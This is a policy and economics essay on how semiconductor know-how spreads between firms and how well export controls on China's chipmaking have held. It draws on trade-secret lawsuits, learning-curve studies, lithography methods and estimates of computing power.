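Liang Mong-song, formerly a senior research director at TSMC, has worked for two of its followers. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's account, reports that Liang left TSMC in 2009 and began teaching at a South Korean university whose main backer is Samsung. His non-compete agreement expired in February 2011, and that July he became a chief technology officer at Samsung. TSMC sued. In August 2015, four years after Liang joined Samsung, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working there until the end of that year, and from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff. No Taiwanese court had previously kept an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired.

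Accounts differ on what the court established. Patterson (2015), in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung*, reported that Liang had leaked secrets including 28 nm technology. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business*, citing the trade newspaper DigiTimes, reported that the ruling drew on outside experts' comparison of the two companies' processes. TIPLO writes only that TSMC accused Liang of disclosing secrets. According to TIPLO, the court barred him from disclosing secrets and from working for Samsung.

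Samsung then beat TSMC to 14 nm production, and *Darth Vader in Semiconductor Industry*, a SemiWiki forum post, gives Liang much of the credit. Liang joined SMIC in 2017. Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that he was to help the company move to FinFETs. SMIC opened its delayed 14 nm line two years after he arrived and was making 7 nm-class chips by 2023.

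Two followers reached FinFETs within a few years of hiring the same person. It is hard to say how much he contributed, because both companies already had large research teams and programmes under way. TSMC seems to have worried about losing more than one person, since it asked the court to protect information about its research staff so that Samsung could not use it for recruiting. More recently, know-how also moved with former ASML engineers who worked on China's EUV prototype.

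### Trade secrets in court

TSMC first sued SMIC in 2003, accusing it of infringing patents and stealing manufacturing technology. In 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in a settlement that also let it use TSMC's patents, according to China Economic Review's *Taiwan semiconductor firm wins legal battle with mainland rival*. TSMC sued again in California in August 2006. It alleged in its complaint that SMIC had copied stolen information "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*.

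In September 2007 the court found a significant probability that SMIC had kept information it should have returned to TSMC and was using it in its 130 nm and smaller processes. According to TSMC's (2007) summary of the order, the court did not grant a full injunction, partly because a mistaken one would severely hurt SMIC, a much smaller company. Two years later a jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, and the companies settled before the jury set damages. TSMC (2009) reported that SMIC accepted a judgment in TSMC's favour and agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid. According to SMIC (2009), the deal also cancelled the roughly $40 million still due under the earlier settlement.

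The case concerned the nodes at which SMIC came closest to the leaders. Copied documents may have helped, but in the same years SMIC also had Taiwanese managers and almost unrestricted access to foreign tools, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

The two settlements were a weak deterrent because they cost SMIC only $335 million in cash, less than 4% of what it later budgeted for a single 14 nm fab. Even if a court orders a company to return documents, its engineers still remember what they learned from them. Trade-secret lawsuits therefore do little to preserve a chokepoint, since they bring compensation years after the know-how has moved.

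### Orders, papers and patents

Customers also spread know-how, because they want more than one supplier. According to the industry website SemiWiki, a chip designer in the 2000s could use TSMC, UMC, SMIC and Chartered almost interchangeably. Designers usually started with TSMC, which was first to each node, and then moved their chips to cheaper foundries as second, third and fourth sources. TSMC did the difficult early work on the process, then shared the more profitable high-volume production with its competitors. The followers received proven designs, which gave them a target to match, and large orders to practise on.

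This channel narrowed at 28 nm. In 2011, TSMC adopted a "gate-last" process, which adds the transistor's metal gate after the hottest manufacturing steps. The other foundries followed Samsung in forming the gate first, and their yields were disappointing. According to SemiWiki, TSMC-compatible processes disappeared long ago. Moving an advanced chip to another foundry now requires redoing much of the design, so a new supplier can no longer count on winning orders just by being cheaper.

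Some know-how leaks without a sale or a theft. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly this happens. On average, rivals learned within about 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

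These figures cover manufacturing in general, and knowing how a process works is much easier than running it. Mansfield's result would explain only about one of the roughly seven years SMIC needed to reach competitive yields at 28 nm.

Ideas in scientific papers spread on a similar timescale. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how ideas spread through the US economy. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology passing between the same firms. A citation shows that somebody knows of an idea, which can be long before anyone produces anything with it.

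Patents disclose inventions in return for a monopoly that usually ends 20 years after filing. They generally expire too late to explain why nodes spread within two decades. The 65 nm node was a commodity by 2008, but patents filed before its production started are only expiring about now. Patents also leave out much of what a fab needs to know. The 2005 settlement let SMIC use TSMC's patents, yet the jury still found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets.

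### Learning by doing

Even with a full recipe, a new line makes many bad chips. Early in a memory chip's life, as many as 90% of the chips on a line can fail, and with experience the failure rate can drop below 10%. Economists call this learning by doing and describe it with a simple rule: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles. As a formula:

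c(Q) = c₁ × Q^β

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative output and β is a negative number. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^β, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^β, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, β is about −0.32. If a chip costs $100 when a firm has made one million, it will cost $80 at two million, $64 at four million and about $26 at 64 million.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated the learning rate for DRAM memory chips. They used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip. Firms do not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming each firm chose its output to maximise profit given what its rivals produced. The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across products.

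They also measured how much firms learned from one another. In their model, a firm's experience is its own output plus a fraction of what other firms have made:

E = own output + α × output of domestic rivals + γ × output of foreign firms

α and γ would both be zero if each firm learned only from its own production, and both be one if it learned as much from a rival's chip as from its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But the other firms together had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of a typical firm's experience still came from them.

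A fraction of 0.3 makes a large difference to a latecomer. Suppose a leader has made 64 million chips and has a single follower. Both start at the same cost, which falls 20% with each doubling of experience. The table compares their costs at three points in the follower's progress, with the leader's output fixed.

| Chips the follower has made | Follower's cost if it learns only from itself | Follower's cost if it also learns from the leader |
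|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.8 times the leader's | 1.45 times the leader's |
| 8 million | 1.95 times | 1.33 times |
| 32 million | 1.25 times | 1.12 times |

With spillovers, the follower starts with a 45% cost disadvantage, which a government could cover with a subsidy. Without them, its chips cost almost four times as much.

Irwin and Klenow found that national borders made no measurable difference to how readily learning passed between firms. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, reached similar conclusions about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. A firm's own experience mattered most, but rivals' experience also counted, and it did not particularly matter whether those rivals were foreign or domestic.

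These results support the decay argument, but they come from an open market. The firms in Irwin and Klenow's data could generally buy the same tools and license from each other. The estimates do not show how learning passed between firms, but Irwin and Klenow suggest it may have spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and informal exchanges between engineers. Export controls and hiring limits restrict these channels. If they reduced the fraction from 0.3 to 0.1, the follower's costs in the first row of the table would be twice the leader's instead of 1.45 times.

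The two studies disagree on whether experience carries over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect in only two of seven DRAM generations. Seven firms entered the market at the 64-kilobit generation without having made the previous one, while five firms left. Gruber found that experience carried over widely in EPROMs. A firm that misses one node starts the next further behind if experience carries over, but gets a fresh chance if it doesn't. In recent years, no new firm has joined TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge of logic chips, which fits Gruber's result better, though the cost of a fab would keep most newcomers out in any case.

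### What does not transfer easily

Chipmaking know-how is hard to transfer partly because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents do not convey. An experienced engineer may recognise the likely cause of a pattern of defects without being able to give a rule for it. The economist John Tilton, whom Irwin and Klenow quote, observed in 1971 that much of what a chipmaker learns either applies only to one operation or can be transferred only with technical assistance from the firm that has it. RCA gave this kind of assistance when it trained Taiwanese engineers for a year.

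Yield tuning also depends on the plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that yields rise through deliberate work to find and remove defects, not simply with volume. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the plant where they develop it, and is lost when the process moves. IBM reduced this loss between its own plants. Its engineers reported in 1982 that plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared the causes of their defects and quickly adopted each other's improvements. To do this, both plants had to share detailed measurements, which a follower cannot expect a rival to do.

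Dependence on particular suppliers also makes know-how harder to transfer. A recipe is designed for particular machines, chemicals and materials, and changing any of them can lower the yield. This was already true of watch chips, for which RCA refused to guarantee results on other equipment. Modern processes depend on far more suppliers, including the thousands that supply parts for ASML's machines. A follower cut off from some of these firms must find substitutes and adjust the recipe for each one.

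Money does not remove these obstacles quickly. The United States has subsidised new fabs and can buy any tool on the market, yet the fabs have been delayed. In *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, Branstetter (2024) says a key cause is a shortage of skilled workers, which he attributes to the long decline of American chip manufacturing. However, he also notes that after the United States cut Huawei off from advanced chips, the company replaced foreign components with Chinese ones faster than observers had expected.

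### Has complexity made imitation harder?

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have grown exponentially more complex since the second industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century. They argue that this complexity offsets the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications. International relations scholars have generally assumed instead that latecomers can catch up quickly by copying what others paid to develop. The Gillis compare Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China should have been the easier case for imitation, because it could draw on foreign investment, trade and cyber-espionage.

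The interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains why stolen designs help less than people think. The designs may be out of date, leave out details or contain instructions that an outsider cannot understand. The missing knowledge is spread among a great many people, so hiring one key engineer is no longer enough. Very small errors, such as impurities in a turbine blade, can cause a modern weapon to fail. Components without defects can also fail when combined, for instance when one corrodes because of the metal next to it.

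The objection the Gillis heard most often, mainly from political scientists, was that a sufficiently determined state will succeed. They answer that practice takes time however much a country wants the result. China had worked on one class of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but in 2019 its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published the Gillis' article. Another critic, Robert Farley, accepted that China trailed the United States in stealth but pointed out that it was ahead of other countries. The Gillis take up his objection in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

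Farley's point also applies to chips, because a follower whose chips are good enough for the forbidden computation can escape the leverage without matching the leader. The Gillis accept that some countries may catch up with time and effort, so their argument is mainly about how quickly they can do so.

Like weapons development, chipmaking requires many things to go right together, but it is more forgiving of failure. A faulty engine can destroy an aircraft, whereas a fab can discard faulty chips and sell the rest. A state willing to pay for low yields can therefore use a process its fabs are far from mastering. Fabs also get much more practice, because they process thousands of wafers a month and can test every chip. For most of the industry's history, a firm that was behind could also buy the most complex tool in the process, the lithography machine, from the leader's supplier.

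SMIC's record fits this milder version of the argument. The company reached 7 nm without EUV machines, though late and in limited quantities. Complexity seems to have made imitation slower and more expensive without preventing it. Complexity could become a greater obstacle at the next nodes, where the lack of EUV machines matters more.

### Could AI models carry the missing know-how?

If know-how is hard to transfer because it is in people's heads, a technology that puts more of it into a file would weaken the Gillis' argument. Gady asked them about an earlier candidate, 3D printing. Andrea Gilli replied that it might make some components easier to copy, because it turns technical details into code for standard machines. But he said it could not produce the most difficult parts, and an imitator would still have to make all the components work together.

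How much know-how an AI model could pass on would depend largely on its training data. A model trained on papers and patents could make published knowledge easier to find and apply, but that knowledge leaves out most of the yield tuning. A model trained on a leading fab's own records of settings and defects might contain adjustments that nobody wrote down as instructions. Anyone who obtained a copy would then have more than blueprints, though the adjustments would still suit the original fab's machines and materials better than their own.

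AI could also help a follower learn faster from its own wafers, without any transfer from another firm. With a learning rate of 30% instead of 20%, a firm would halve its costs after about two doublings of output instead of three. The leader could use the same methods, so the gap between the two firms might stay the same. But the follower would still reach any given node sooner, which is what matters if the rules depend on denying it chips of a certain performance.

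## How well have controls on the newest tools held since 2019?

Controls on EUV machines, the narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain, have held so far. Seven years after the Netherlands stopped ASML from sending the machines to China, no Chinese fab uses one to make chips. But SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips with older machines, and Chinese companies have found several ways to use advanced chips made abroad.

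It is too early to tell whether the decay argument holds for these controls. Under that argument, a chokepoint lasts one to two decades, which would end between 2028 and 2038 if counted from the start of EUV production in 2018. The results so far depend on the measure. The gap between SMIC's best node and TSMC's has stopped closing. The gap in computing power is narrowing as a ratio but widening in absolute terms. Chinese fabs buy a growing share of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but they still use ASML's machines to print every advanced chip they make.

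### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The first American controls targeted individual companies, above all the electronics firm Huawei. From October 2022 they covered the whole country. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) set out most of the main steps:

- 2019: The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to sell to it. The Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China.
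- 2020: The United States extends its rules to any firm in the world that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei. In December it lists SMIC.
- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to all of China.
- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands reach an informal agreement with the United States in January and then restrict some of their own chipmaking tools. The United States lowers its limits after Nvidia designs chips that fall just below them.
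- September 2024: The Netherlands extends its licensing to more immersion DUV machines and to measurement and inspection tools.
- December 2024: The United States adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. It also restricts tools that serve both old and new nodes, and software that adapts DUV machines for finer work.
- 2025: The United States announces a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January and later withdraws it. In August it lets Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the proceeds.
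- November 2026: The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres and their orders from foreign foundries.

Chinese firms used the time between these steps to stock up. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that they bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, or 70% of the company's immersion sales. The Entity List also covers only the companies it names. As of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the memory maker CXMT was not on the list and could still buy American tools, although it leads China's effort to make HBM.

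The latest rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, TSMC could check the performance of certain Chinese designs and make the chips if they fell below the American limits. It must now presume that an advanced design from an affected Chinese customer is restricted. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has told staff to halt such orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has an American licence. These customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, provided the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely. The US list of approved designers contains no company from mainland China.

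One source told Reuters, which could not verify the arrangements, that some Chinese designers of AI chips had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. If so, the chokepoint at the foundry had failed to stop them for years. TSMC's response shows how fast a chokepoint works when a government uses it. The company changed its terms within a day or so, and Samsung reportedly suspended some Chinese shipments too.

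### Printing 7 nm chips with older machines

A standard formula gives the finest pattern of parallel lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-spacing = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV machine uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.27, the half-spacing is about 39 nm, so the lines are 77 nm apart. ASML rates its standard EUV machine at a half-spacing of 13 nm, or lines 26 nm apart.

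In TSMC's processes, the tightest wires are roughly 40 nm apart at the 7 nm node and about 30 nm apart at 5 nm. EUV can print both in one pass. A fab with only DUV machines has to build up the pattern in stages, a method called multi-patterning. In one common version:

1. The machine prints lines 77 nm apart in a temporary material.
2. The fab covers the lines with a thin film, then etches the film off all the flat surfaces. A thin wall of film remains on both sides of each line.
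3. The fab dissolves the original lines. There are now two walls for every line, about 38 nm apart.
4. The walls serve as a mask for etching the layer below. For a finer pattern, the fab first repeats the second and third steps on the walls, which brings the spacing down to about 19 nm.
5. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into the shapes that the circuit needs.

One round of doubling is just enough for wires 40 nm apart but not for wires 30 nm apart, which is one reason 5 nm is so much harder than 7 nm without EUV. A fab can also divide a pattern between two, three or four masks and expose them one after another, so that each set of lines falls in the gaps left by the others.

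Both methods use up machine time. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, of which about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures on DUV machines. It estimates that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each additional exposure also requires more coating, etching and cleaning, so a fab of a given size finishes fewer wafers.

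Extra exposures lower yield because they have to line up. ASML's best immersion machines can place one pattern on another to within about 2.5 nm, which is a noticeable fraction of the distance between wires. If each exposure of a critical layer spoiled 1% of the chips, 89% of chips with 12 critical layers would survive with one exposure per layer, but only 70% would survive with three.

### SMIC's best node

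SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a year before it reached volume production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that SMIC made them with stockpiled ASML machines, not Chinese lithography. The chips were a real advance in running foreign machines, but they are little evidence of China's ability to build such machines.

SMIC's newest process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, a processor for Huawei's phones. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), based on a teardown of the chip, found that SMIC had made it with DUV machines and that it was of production quality. If N+3 counts as a 5 nm process, SMIC reached 5 nm five years after TSMC, the same lag as at 7 nm. If it is closer to 7 nm or 6 nm, as an earlier TechInsights comparison found, SMIC has improved an old generation but not reached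 the next one, and its lag at 5 nm is over six years and growing.

The finished phones compare somewhat better. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged the Kirin 9030 Pro's performance to be similar to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Huawei's designers seem to have made up for part of the difference in manufacturing, so a lag measured in nodes can overstate how far behind the product is.

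Cost is a clearer sign of strain. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working chip would cost SMIC nearly six times as much. American Affairs also describes low and inconsistent yields, which it attributes to pressure on SMIC to push ASML's machines beyond their intended use to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

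### Why a phone chip is easier than an AI chip

TechInsights doubts that N+3 will be viable for data-centre AI chips. These are much larger than phone processors, and the firm expects the limits of DUV and the newness of the process to keep their yields low. It thinks SMIC might continue anyway out of national pride, without commercial success.

Size matters because defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a larger chip is more likely to catch one. The simplest model of this is:

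yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table applies it to three sizes. A phone processor covers about 1 cm² and Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, about 8 cm². The defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC does not publish its own.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 1 cm² | Yield at 4 cm² | Yield at 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
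| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |

At the highest defect rate, a fab could run a reasonable business making phone chips and still be almost unable to make a chip the size of the H100. This supports TechInsights' reasoning, but the table also suggests two ways round the problem. Defect rates usually fall as a fab gains practice with a new process, and large chips benefit most. Designers can also split a processor into smaller pieces, test them separately and join the good ones in one package. At 0.5 defects per cm², two 4 cm² pieces would use the silicon about seven times as efficiently as a single 8 cm² chip. Switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest would raise usable output further.

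The judgement about viability is also partly commercial, so it matters less if the state covers the losses. SMIC can already supply Huawei with 7 nm-class AI chips, but it is unclear how many.

### How many advanced chips can China make?

The American Enterprise Institute calculates that an immersion machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour could perform 2.4 million exposures a year. It roughly estimates that the 90 or so machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 could therefore sustain production of several million 7 nm-class wafers a year.

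That figure is best read as an upper limit on what the lithography machines could produce. Machines stop for maintenance, many make memory or older chips, and a fab also needs enough of every other kind of tool. The OECD estimates China's entire capacity below 20 nm at the equivalent of about 2 million full-size wafers a year. It expects its estimate for China to be too low, but even so, the country can't be making several million 7 nm wafers with one year's purchases.

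Huawei doesn't need nearly that many. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon in its AI processors. If about 80 large dies fit on a wafer and only 20% work, 100,000 wafers a year would be enough. That is about a quarter of the planned output of SMIC's 14 nm fab. So the number of immersion machines in China probably isn't what limits Huawei at present. Yield, HBM and packaging are more likely limits. The American Enterprise Institute lists logic, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips.

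Actual output is still small. The same think tank estimates that China produces only 1% to 2% of the capacity of the American-led supply chain. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but most contained dies that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled. Figures for Chinese AI chips up to 2025 therefore overstate Chinese manufacturing. Whether SMIC can replace this supply will become clear only as the stockpile runs out.

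### Is the gap in computing power narrowing or widening?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) calls the gap in computing power between the U.S. and China "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US report*). It also finds that China trails in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and the software that runs on Nvidia's chips. Several of these weaknesses predate the controls, so the controls may explain less of the gap than the commission suggests.

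The commission's executive summary charts data from the research group Epoch AI. Cowhig (2026), in *On US*, a translator's blog post with commentary by ChatGPT, gives approximate figures from the chart. The figures cover all the computing power that each country's main chip designers had supplied by a given date, wherever the chips were made or installed. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one H100.

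| Date | American designers | Chinese designers | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50 million | 45,000 | 56 to 1 | 2.46 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6.70 million | 185,000 | 36 to 1 | 6.52 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 20.00 million | 750,000 | 27 to 1 | 19.25 million |

The gap between the American and Chinese totals narrowed as a ratio but widened as a difference. In less than two years, the ratio of the American total to the Chinese total halved, because the Chinese total grew almost 17-fold and the American total grew eightfold. Over the same period, the difference between them grew nearly eightfold, to 19 million.

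The widening difference is weak evidence that China is falling behind for good. In 2025 the Chinese total quadrupled and the American total tripled. If both kept growing at those rates, the Chinese total would catch up in about eleven years, though the difference would widen for the first ten. Neither rate is likely to last that long. The ratio of the American total to the Chinese total is also shrinking more slowly than before. It fell at an annual rate of about 44% during 2024 and 26% in 2025, but three data points are too few to establish a trend.

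China looks further behind when single chips are compared. David Feith, in testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, puts Nvidia's best AI chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and expects that the multiple could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, then three months old, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this needs more electricity, more links between chips, and production in volume, which SMIC finds difficult.

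Chinese companies also have far more computing power than Chinese chips provide. Epoch AI's estimates of the hardware that had reached each country by June 2026 give a ratio of only about 7 to 1. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, breaks the Chinese side down by source. Cowhig reproduces its October 2026 estimates, which come from a model and not from a count of chips:

| Source of China's computing power | End of 2026 (H100 equivalents) | End of 2027 (H100 equivalents) |
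|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 1.70 million | 3.00 million |
| Legal imports | 0.85 million | 1.35 million |
| Smuggled chips | 1.00 million | 1.60 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1.00 million | 2.80 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

On these estimates, foreign chips supply more than 60% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and that share remains exposed to the chokepoints. The study predates the November rules. If those rules ended all remote use and companies found no substitute, the 2027 total would fall from 8.8 million to about 6 million, half of it from Chinese chips.

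The row for domestic production matters most for hardware enforcement, because Chinese fabs need not include the checks that makers of imported and rented chips could agree to build in. The forecast implies that China will have made 2.5 million H100 equivalents of its own by around the middle of 2027. American designers had supplied that many worldwide by the first quarter of 2024. By this measure China is roughly three and a half years behind, much less than the lag in lithography suggests. The comparison is only approximate, because the two sets of figures come from different organisations with different methods.

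Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects the gap to 2030 under two American policies. In one, the government lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The ratios compare computing power installed in the United States with all computing power available to Chinese firms.

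| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits rental | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforces strictly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome lies between these two scenarios. The projections suggest that strict enforcement would add most to the American lead if Chinese chipmaking stays weak, raising it from 5 to 17. If Chinese fabs expand quickly, strict enforcement would raise the lead only from 3 to 5. The effectiveness of controls on finished chips by 2030 would therefore depend heavily on how well the controls on chipmaking tools had worked. Rhodium's scenarios assume a fixed pace of Chinese expansion in each case, though strict enforcement might itself affect that pace.

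### Chinese tools for mature and advanced nodes

Chinese fabs could in principle catch up in chips while still depending on foreign machines. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) also makes this distinction. Dependence is falling quickly for most kinds of equipment. Chinese toolmakers received 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. Their share was over 40% for etching and deposition machines and 25% for measurement tools, but only 18% for lithography, mostly machines for older chips and packaging.

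These shares will probably keep rising, because since the end of 2025 fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. This guaranteed market gives toolmakers practice, but it also means their sales are no longer good evidence of quality. In March 2026, however, a founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip firms jointly called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

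The most important recent step was in immersion DUV, where China has begun producing its own machines, according to Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Reuters, July 2026). The maker is Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that took in engineers from two earlier lithography firms. It planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML supplies around 130 a year. Even the 2027 target is less than a quarter of what Chinese firms appear to have bought from ASML in 2024.

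The achievement is smaller than it looks from the numbers alone. Aishengna has not published the speed or accuracy of its machines, and the first ones are going to fabs for testing. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that high-volume manufacturing depends on reliability over thousands of wafer runs, which a handful of machines cannot demonstrate. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and the 2026 target is low because of late deliveries. Tighter Japanese controls could therefore stop production of the machines, even though they count as Chinese. China also has a record of premature announcements. The state-owned toolmaker SMEE announced a 28 nm-capable immersion machine in 2023, and no fab ever put it into use.

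Even mediocre Chinese lithography machines would have some value as insurance. ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own staff often provide it. If the Netherlands stopped this service, as the American Enterprise Institute recommends, Chinese fabs would need replacements within a few years. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as the organiser of China's effort to build its own machines, backing suppliers and connecting them with SMIC and other chipmakers. The first solid evidence of success would be production wafers from an Aishengna machine, with published throughput and yield.

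### How far away is a Chinese EUV machine?

China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). By that December the machine had not produced any working chips. The official target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

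The ban on EUV machines didn't effectively cover their parts or the people who understood them. The builders used components from older ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Former ASML engineers, working under aliases, reverse-engineered the design, and Reuters' sources thought the project would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting such specialists since 2019 with signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The main obstacle now is the optics, because the project has struggled to find anything comparable to the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

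China's EUV light sources are also too weak for mass production. ASML's production machines have sources of roughly 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a source that it says is made from 90% Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. Resist needs a certain dose of light, so each exposure would take 40 times as long with a 15-watt source as with a 600-watt one, all else being equal. A source this weak can support experiments, but a fab using it could not recover its costs. A production source must also run steadily for months, and Langdao Silex has not yet solved the problem of long-term stability.

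Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-funded projects were under pressure to show results. These motives are good reasons to discount Langdao Silex's timetable, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which China kept secret until journalists found it.

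ASML's history gives a longer estimate than any of these. It had a working prototype in 2001, and the first chips made with its EUV machines went on sale in 2019. If China took the same 18 years, counting from early 2025, it would reach that point in 2043. China should be faster because it knows the method works, can study finished machines and employs people who helped build them. But ASML could buy the best mirrors, lasers and other parts from anywhere in the world, while China also has to replace many of these suppliers.

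The Chinese target of 2028, the 2030 estimate and the Korean experts' doubts about the period before 2036 all concern a first machine or first chips, which would still be well short of the commodity EUV nodes that the decay argument expects over the same period. SMIC took about five years to get from its first 28 nm test wafers to industry-standard yields, using finished machines from ASML. If China printed its first EUV chips in 2030 and improved its yields as quickly as SMIC did, it would reach competitive yields in about 2035, 17 years after EUV production began.

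## Do export controls shorten the life of the advantage they use?

Controls do seem to make their targets work harder on substitutes. In the study best designed to test this, Chinese firms spent about half as much again on research after American controls cut off some of their imports. But controls also deny the target machines and chips that it would have learned from, and China was trying to replace foreign chip technology years before the main controls began. Whether controls shorten the life of a chokepoint depends on which effect is larger:

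time to a substitute with controls = time without controls + L − A

L is the number of years the target loses because it can't buy, study or practise with the best foreign technology. A is the number of years it gains because it spends more on a substitute and its own suppliers face less foreign competition at home. Researchers have found signs of both effects in China but have not estimated either in years for advanced chipmaking.

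The two effects also fall on different firms. A ban on exporting machines to China hurts the fabs that would have used the machines and helps the local toolmakers that would have competed with them. China's lag in chips could therefore grow while its lag in tools shrinks.

### Why using a chokepoint could wear it out

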